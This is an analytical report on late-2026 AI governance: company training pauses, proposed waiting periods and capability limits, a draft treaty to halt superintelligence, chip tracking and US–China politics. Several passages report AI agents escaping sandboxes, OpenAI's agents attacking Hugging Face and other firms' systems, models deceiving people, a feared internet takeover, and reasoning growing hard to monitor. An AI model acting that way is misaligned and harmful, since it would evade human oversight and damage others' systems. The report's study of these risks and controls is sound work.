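OpenAI spent much of its 11-day pause in September testing its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and cut off internet access before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Greg Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

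But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to start again, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reported further weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

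Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic says it will postpone its next model's training again if it isn't satisfied in January.

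According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "substantial". He reasoned that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the lead over China. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks the year before.

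The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has. It released two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post also cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. But that delayed a release, and researchers inside a company can keep using a model that customers can't buy.

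### Amodei's two essays

Earlier in 2026, Amodei had written that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He thought the method for building it was too simple, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back. By September he had changed his mind about slowing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet.

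He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers now have something to study. In his view, even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

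Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step might require the US government to grant exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

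The second essay appeared on 30 November, along with the announcement of the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he argued that the size of the risk depends on choices, and he set out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Companies at or near the frontier would have to:

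- assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents
- accept tests and audits by a government agency or a licensed third party, after which the authorities could block the model
- give independent evaluators access close to that of employees
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, or longer if the agency decides so
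- meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability, or have the authorities halt its training or use

American states could in most areas go further than the federal law, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the audits would be very effective, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators only part of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. That condition would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, leaving only his beliefs that the benefits are too large to give up and that AI can be safe.

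### A limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal later the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future to it.

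They suggest measuring capability with perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 20% lowers the perplexity to 5.

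Perplexity can rank models tested on the same text, but it is a poor way to compare them with people. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse than people at most jobs. RL can also make a model far better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The first threshold would instead depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Brockman says monitoring is getting harder as models do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning.

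Amodei would give government authorities the power to block a model, while Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't name an enforcer. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed people and that every leading company should be willing to make the commitment. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, that could audit the most capable projects and restrict how companies used them, and it raised the idea of limiting how much AI could improve in a year. Business Standard notes that there is still no agreed measure of how far a model may exceed people, or of when one can safely help to train its successor.

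### How a 60 to 90 day wait would limit speed

A fixed waiting period barely affects slow development but severely limits fast development. Suppose researchers need each model to help build the next one, so that the waiting period adds to the time each generation takes. The table shows how many generations a company could complete in a year.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
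|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

However fast AI becomes at building its successors, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, compared with up to 26 for a 14-day wait.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 km/h when he ought to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would be more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for.

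Even these totals are optimistic. Companies could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. The proposed law would apply only to models with greatly improved capabilities, which might encourage a company to release its improvements in small steps. It would also not limit how much each generation could improve on the last. The agency's power to extend a wait would help with large jumps, but only if the agency noticed them.

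### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents explain OpenAI's halts best, since a security failure came before both its August and its September pause. It is less clear whether an incident led to Anthropic's November delay. Amodei said that no incident at the company had prompted it, but he had cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down.

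Employees had some influence too. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers had asked for the means to slow development. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, said publicly that he had quit Anthropic because he thought AI might kill everyone. Joe Benton, who had worked on safety there, also announced his departure that week. Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, and in an interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had probably started work on the essay and the commitment to admit outside evaluators before the resignation, because three days is a short time for both. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, because KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that stopped its release.

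Amodei describes how staff can affect a company. He asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those employers then take more interest in those practices.

There is much less evidence that public anger caused the halts. OpenAI's pauses came before the November elections, and Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October said that it had decided to delay pre-training by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. The election result therefore can't have caused either company's decision, although both had presumably seen the polls. Altman and Brockman's essay leaves the central decision to society but does not mention voters or data centres.

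No existing law explains the halts either. Europe's AI Act and the laws of California and New York require large developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents, but they don't limit how fast models improve. The companies may have been preparing for stricter rules. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for restrictions were growing shortly before a change of power in Washington. A company that proposes a law has a better chance of getting one it can accept. But Amodei had been asking for compulsory tests since June, before the break-ins became public and well before the election.

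Suspicion about the share offering is reasonable. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares closed 15.9% higher. But the prospectus had already listed the delay among the risks to investors, which suggests that the company expected it to be costly. The delay is also likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

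The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors welcomed caution. An index provider added the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software, and the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. The offering could explain why Amodei waited until 30 November to publicise the delay, but not why Anthropic delayed the training.

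A shortage of staff or chips is the hardest explanation to test, because only Anthropic knows whether it could have started on time. The company wanted its most sensitive training to run on the new secure clusters, and if those were not ready in November, some delay may have been unavoidable. Postponing a large training run also frees chips for paying customers.

### What competition still prevented

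Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence for the conditional version of the inevitability argument, since a company founded by people worried about AI gave up its most important promise because others had not made the same one.

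In November Anthropic held back anyway, with rivals only months behind. The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic thinks six weeks is about the longest delay it can risk. It could lose its whole lead if it pledged to pause for as long as safety requires, but when it sets the length of a delay itself, it can estimate beforehand how much it would lose.

Other companies carried on, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the month Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. The companies that slowed down mostly delayed training or internal work and kept selling their existing products,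 as one would expect of firms that need the income to keep competing.

Altman and Brockman complain that they have to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This uncertainty helps explain why the companies' own halts lasted weeks, while both companies ask for common rules that would last much longer.

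### What a delay is worth

Even if superintelligence is coming anyway, a delay of six weeks or two years could give people time to learn about its effects. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the trade-off between developing a technology further and waiting. In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm decides how far to develop it and can never go back to a lower level. People can learn about some of the technology's effects by developing it further, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which postpones any benefits.

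The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and cares less about harm. If the technology is worth *v* to society, it is worth *g*(*v*) to the firm, where *g* is an increasing convex function and *g*(0) = 0. This makes gains count for more relative to losses, as when a company keeps much of the profit and other people suffer much of the damage. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants, so she looks for the rule whose worst-case result is best.

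Under the best rule, the regulator works out how far she would develop the technology at each date if she controlled it herself, given what she would know by then. She forbids the firm to go further and otherwise leaves it alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the cap changes as she learns more, and they prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee.

Part of the proof is simple. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so she can't guarantee a better result than she would get by deciding herself. A firm that goes up to the limit gives her that result. If it stops short, it must have a reason, such as bad news. The firm cares less about harm than society does, so a reason strong enough for it is also strong enough for society, and the firm's caution can't make the result worse.

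They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. Their theorem is about regulators, but Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows why that second property matters. Few people will rely on a promise if its maker will want to change it just when keeping it becomes difficult.

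An example with invented numbers shows what waiting can be worth. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm valued at −500. Suppose also that waiting a year shrinks the value of either result, good or bad, by a tenth.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then build | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
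| Wait a year with a 50% chance of spotting the danger, if there is one, and stopping | 0.9 × (90 − 25) = 58.5 |
| Wait a year with a 50% chance of removing the danger, if there is one, then build | 0.9 × (95 − 25) = 63 |

Waiting is a waste if nobody learns or fixes anything in the meantime. If a danger exists, waiting needs only about a 9% chance of revealing it to be better than building immediately, provided that people then stop. If they would build anyway, knowing about the danger has no value in this calculation.

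The last row of the table matters most for the date-only version of the inevitability argument, because in that version the technology arrives whatever happens. A year's delay is still worthwhile if it gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow for this by letting a bad technology become a good one over time. They assume that this change is no more likely, and may be less likely, once the technology has reached a large scale, which is a reason to wait while the scale is still small.

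The model contains no figures, so Amodei's 60 to 90 days do not come from it. The agency's power to extend the wait resembles the model's adaptive limit, because officials could respond to what they learned. Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits" are even closer to it, since they would cap how capable an AI model could be and raise the cap as confidence grew.

But the model assumes one firm and one regulator who can see how far the technology has gone and forbid the next step. It leaves out rivals in other countries, secret projects and firms that move abroad. A company that waits alone may find the danger in time to stop its own project, but a competitor could still go ahead. The option to stop is much less useful unless the same limit applies to every developer close to building a superintelligence.

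## Whether governments could halt superintelligence

A company can slow its own work, but only governments can impose the same limit on every developer. To halt superintelligence, they would need both the ability to find and stop the work anywhere in the world and the will to do it. Governments might have the ability for years without choosing to use it, or they might decide to act only after a halt has become impossible.

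### Why chips are the chokepoint

Anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. A small number of factories produce nearly all of the best ones, and most of those belong to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and on a type of memory that comes mostly from three suppliers. Chips are therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a few parties can control a technology. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, according to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that Yudkowsky founded, and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.)

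Chips, like the uranium that nuclear inspectors measure, are hard to make and impossible to copy. A trained model is much harder to control. The largest models anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Governments that control chips can therefore prevent training far more easily than they can prevent use, so a halt has to come before somebody trains a dangerous model.

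### A treaty drafted in advance

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that most other countries would join, and they think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe.

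The draft treaty limits the number of operations, or basic calculations, that a developer may use to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
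| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Developers had already exceeded the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit capability itself, but they limit computation because inspectors can measure it.

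Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, so the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. The example is only partly encouraging, because Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving and the limits lapsed two years later. Scher and colleagues accept that such precedents show that a measure is possible, but not that it would work for AI.

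To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips between sites, and inspectors would have to certify that broken chips had been destroyed.

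The cut-off of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep an unmonitored cluster with little risk that it would secretly train a prohibited model.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China does not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one used for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

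The draft would also restrict research, because developers with better algorithms can train an equally capable model with less computation. Governments would ban work that makes general AI models more capable or that would help people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a ban could be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Officials could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if many of the best researchers disappeared from public view. The biologists' halt in 1974 covered a few types of experiment for less than a year, whereas this ban would cover the central work of a large industry and have no end date.

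### Secret projects and open defiance

A country might sign the treaty and hide some of its chips. If it ran 10,000 hidden H100s at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. In a year they could do more than 100 times the permitted amount of training.

This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to find chips that companies have already bought, as well as track new ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, so finding 99% of the world's supply might not be enough. Governments would search using sales records, satellite images, electricity use, spies and informants. A site with 10,000 H100s draws well over 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide completely but not unusual for a factory or a military base. Military sites are especially hard to check, because even a country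 with no hidden chips may refuse to let a rival inspect them.

Inspectors can detect cheating, but they can't stop a country that expels them. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, its members could try to disrupt the project, and Peter Barnett writes that in extreme cases this might mean military force.

Such threats might deter a small country, but they would be much less credible against China or the United States. Those two would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections and must reach consensus before taking any new action. The draft therefore seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat to resume training if the other cheated. In 1946 Baruch tried to solve this problem by removing the veto over punishments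 for atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union would not accept it.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan, in which countries would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A government that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to react. They rejected this plan so that people could keep using existing AI. Under their own plan, a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres and could start training almost immediately. They also admit that leaders might suspect a secret project abroad and have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and race.

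### Power and lost benefits

A government that can track chips, approve training and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. They propose to limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly and having several countries share control.

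Their answer is strongest if the people who build a superintelligence can control it. If nobody can, as the authors expect, the danger is extinction rather than dictatorship. Either way, the treaty would give the United States and China a veto over large-scale AI training everywhere. Other countries might reasonably object, especially since those that refused to join could not own large clusters.

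A long halt would also give up whatever benefits more capable models might have brought, such as new medicines. The authors acknowledge this, along with heavy costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of the American lead. People could still use existing models, and officials could exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Earlier bans on technology often depended on substitutes like these. The more useful existing models are, the less people lose by stopping there, though patients with incurable diseases might still lose the chance of a cure.

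How someone weighs these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey cited in the proposal, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. A 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up a great deal. Somebody who puts the chance at one in 10,000 might prefer ordinary regulation, and researchers can't yet determine by measurement which estimate is right.

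### How governments could lose the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett asks what would happen if governments decided to halt development only later. He lists fifteen developments that would make a halt harder and rates how easily people could undo each one. The table groups these developments.

| Development | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve, or a new approach needs far less computation | Almost impossible |
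| Somebody trains or releases a dangerous model, or one spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Chips and chip factories spread to many places | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train across many small clusters, or limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the United States and China lose their dominance | Difficult |
| Owners tamper with chip monitoring | Yes |
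| Companies gain political influence, or countries refuse inspections or won't enforce the rules | Yes |

Most of the political obstacles to a halt are reversible, unlike the worst technical ones. An election or an accident can change a government's position in a few weeks, but researchers will still know the algorithms they have discovered. Today's lack of political will is therefore a weaker argument against a future halt than a loss of the technical means would be.

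Better algorithms would erode the treaty's limits even if nobody cheated. Peter Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and sixty each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years at the slower rate (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), or in just over one year at the faster rate. Somebody could then train it on 16 H100s in a week, without telling anyone. The inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

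Automated research could make a halt harder to verify. An AI system that can do research doesn't need to attend interviews and could run as thousands of copies. If one existed, inspectors would have to check how people used chips to run models as well as to train them. Companies routinely save many copies of a model during training, so nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted.

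Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They wanted to halt AI development before AI could automate AI research. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI was doing part of their research, though still under human direction. This may not be the degree of automation that Scher and colleagues had in mind, but their claim that a limit on training would be enough is weaker now than when they made it.

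Peter Barnett recommends five measures that would keep a halt possible without starting one:

- Find out where existing chips are, fit new ones with a device that reports their location, and encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip manufacturing in a few places by controlling exports of the equipment.
- Develop ways to tell training apart from ordinary use without exposing private data.
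- Make companies report what their models can do, what goes wrong and how many chips they have, and protect employees who speak out.
- Begin sharing information with China, for example about the locations of large data centres.

Most of these would also help a government that only wanted to slow development, for example with the waiting periods that Amodei proposed. The second could backfire, though, because a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own. If China succeeded in doing so, the supply would be less concentrated.

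Barnett can't say when it will be too late for governments to halt superintelligence, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model would be too capable. This uncertainty makes the warning hard to disprove, but it is also a reason to take the less burdensome measures early.

### What governments have been willing to do

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois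 has also passed a law on frontier AI, but none of these laws stops a company from building a more capable model.

The European Union has delayed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed some of these rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and others by a year, to August 2028. Separate duties on makers of the largest general models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to assess and reduce serious risks but do not limit how capable a model can be.

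President Trump has resisted going even that far. In September 2026 he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Because nobody can enforce the accord, it would do little to help companies that wanted to slow down together.

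At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that called for care. He also said he would not allow "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He calls all AI "superintelligence", so his claim that America leads the world in it does not mean anyone has built the kind of system this report discusses.

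### Congress after the elections

Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described Congress's chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut" by mid-September. The new Congress will meet in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

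Members of Congress have proposed several bills that go beyond reporting rules. The table draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | Main supporter | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
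| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna, Democrat | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes |

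The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to the proposed treaty. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the bill's pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's limit, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The criteria in its unusual definition of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other companies' systems, so existing models could fall under the definition, depending on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

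Passing any of these bills will be hard. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, the party would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. AP reported on 4 December that Democrats had not agreed on whether a federal law should replace state laws. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts more investigations and budget fights than new laws.

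Even so, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety since the vote. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Sanders has called for a national emergency over AI. A new campaign called Irreplaceable is spending at least a million dollars to promote a halt to frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze. By early December, none of this had produced a binding federal limit.

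Congress may act first on chip exports. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding restrictions on exports to China to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from renting them remotely. Its supporters want to keep America ahead, but it might also slow the spread of chips, which worries Peter Barnett.

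### The argument from China

Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development is that China would catch up. The argument is that China is close behind, that it would keep going if the United States stopped, and that the country with the most capable AI would gain a decisive advantage.

The evidence puts China close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei puts the gap at no more than six to twelve months, and early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged seven months since 2023. A year-long American pause would therefore probably erase the lead. But copying an existing model is easier than going beyond it, since followers can learn from what the leader publishes or sells. If the Americans stopped, China could therefore reach superintelligence more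 than seven months later than they would have.

It is much less clear that China would carry on regardless of what the United States did. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi has also called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation". He risks little by saying this, and a country that is behind benefits from rules that hold back the one ahead. He also promotes open-source models, which would be hard to combine with a strict halt because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. His words are therefore poor evidence that he would sign the treaty. But neither government is known to have offered the other a mutual halt, so nobody can say Beijing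 has refused one.

In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. After Shenzhen he said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These steps are roughly where Peter Barnett's fifth measure would begin, but they include no inspections and no limit on training.

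The American government has not always acted as if the lead over China were decisive. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, the administration had been willing to supply China with chips even though it thought the race would decide America's future. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months for the H200 decision, so commercial interests can apparently override the fear of China in decisions about selling chips, though not in decisions about slowing AI development.

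Even if this argument is right, it only rules out one country stopping alone. It is a version of the conditional argument, and it would not apply if both countries agreed to stop and could check that the other had done so. The strongest reply is that they could not check well enough, because of secret sites and chips that are already scattered. In that case, measures for tracking chips matter most to people who fear China.

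### Whether belief in inevitability fulfils itself

Fisher and Severini argued that people help bring about AGI by believing it is inevitable. If legislators believe this, they might not try to stop superintelligence, because they assume they would fail. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this belief in six AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

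The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, while noting what the speakers seemed to take for granted about AI. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the national interest.

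William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, likewise said there was no way to put the genie back. Altman said OpenAI could either release its technology gradually so that society could adapt, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building it.

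Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI, even though Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

Leach's evidence shows that industry witnesses and senators used the same language, but it can't show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, months before Dally did, so he didn't get the phrase from Dally. Blumenthal made his prediction at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause. Leach gives typical quotations instead of counting how often each idea appeared, and she has no comparison group of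 legislators who never heard the industry's case.

Blumenthal's later actions also fit her conclusion poorly. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing. A licensing authority could slow development by refusing licences, and neither senator would have proposed one if he thought laws could do nothing. Congress never passed the plan.

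Blumenthal was right that nobody would pause in 2023. That may be because he understood the pressures on the companies, or because people like him did not try to change them. Researchers cannot tell which from a transcript. They would need something like an experiment in which some legislators heard that AI was unstoppable and others did not, followed by a record of which laws each group supported. Nobody seems to have run one. If the belief that AI was unstoppable did hold Congress back in 2023, the effect was not permanent, because three years later members of both chambers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.
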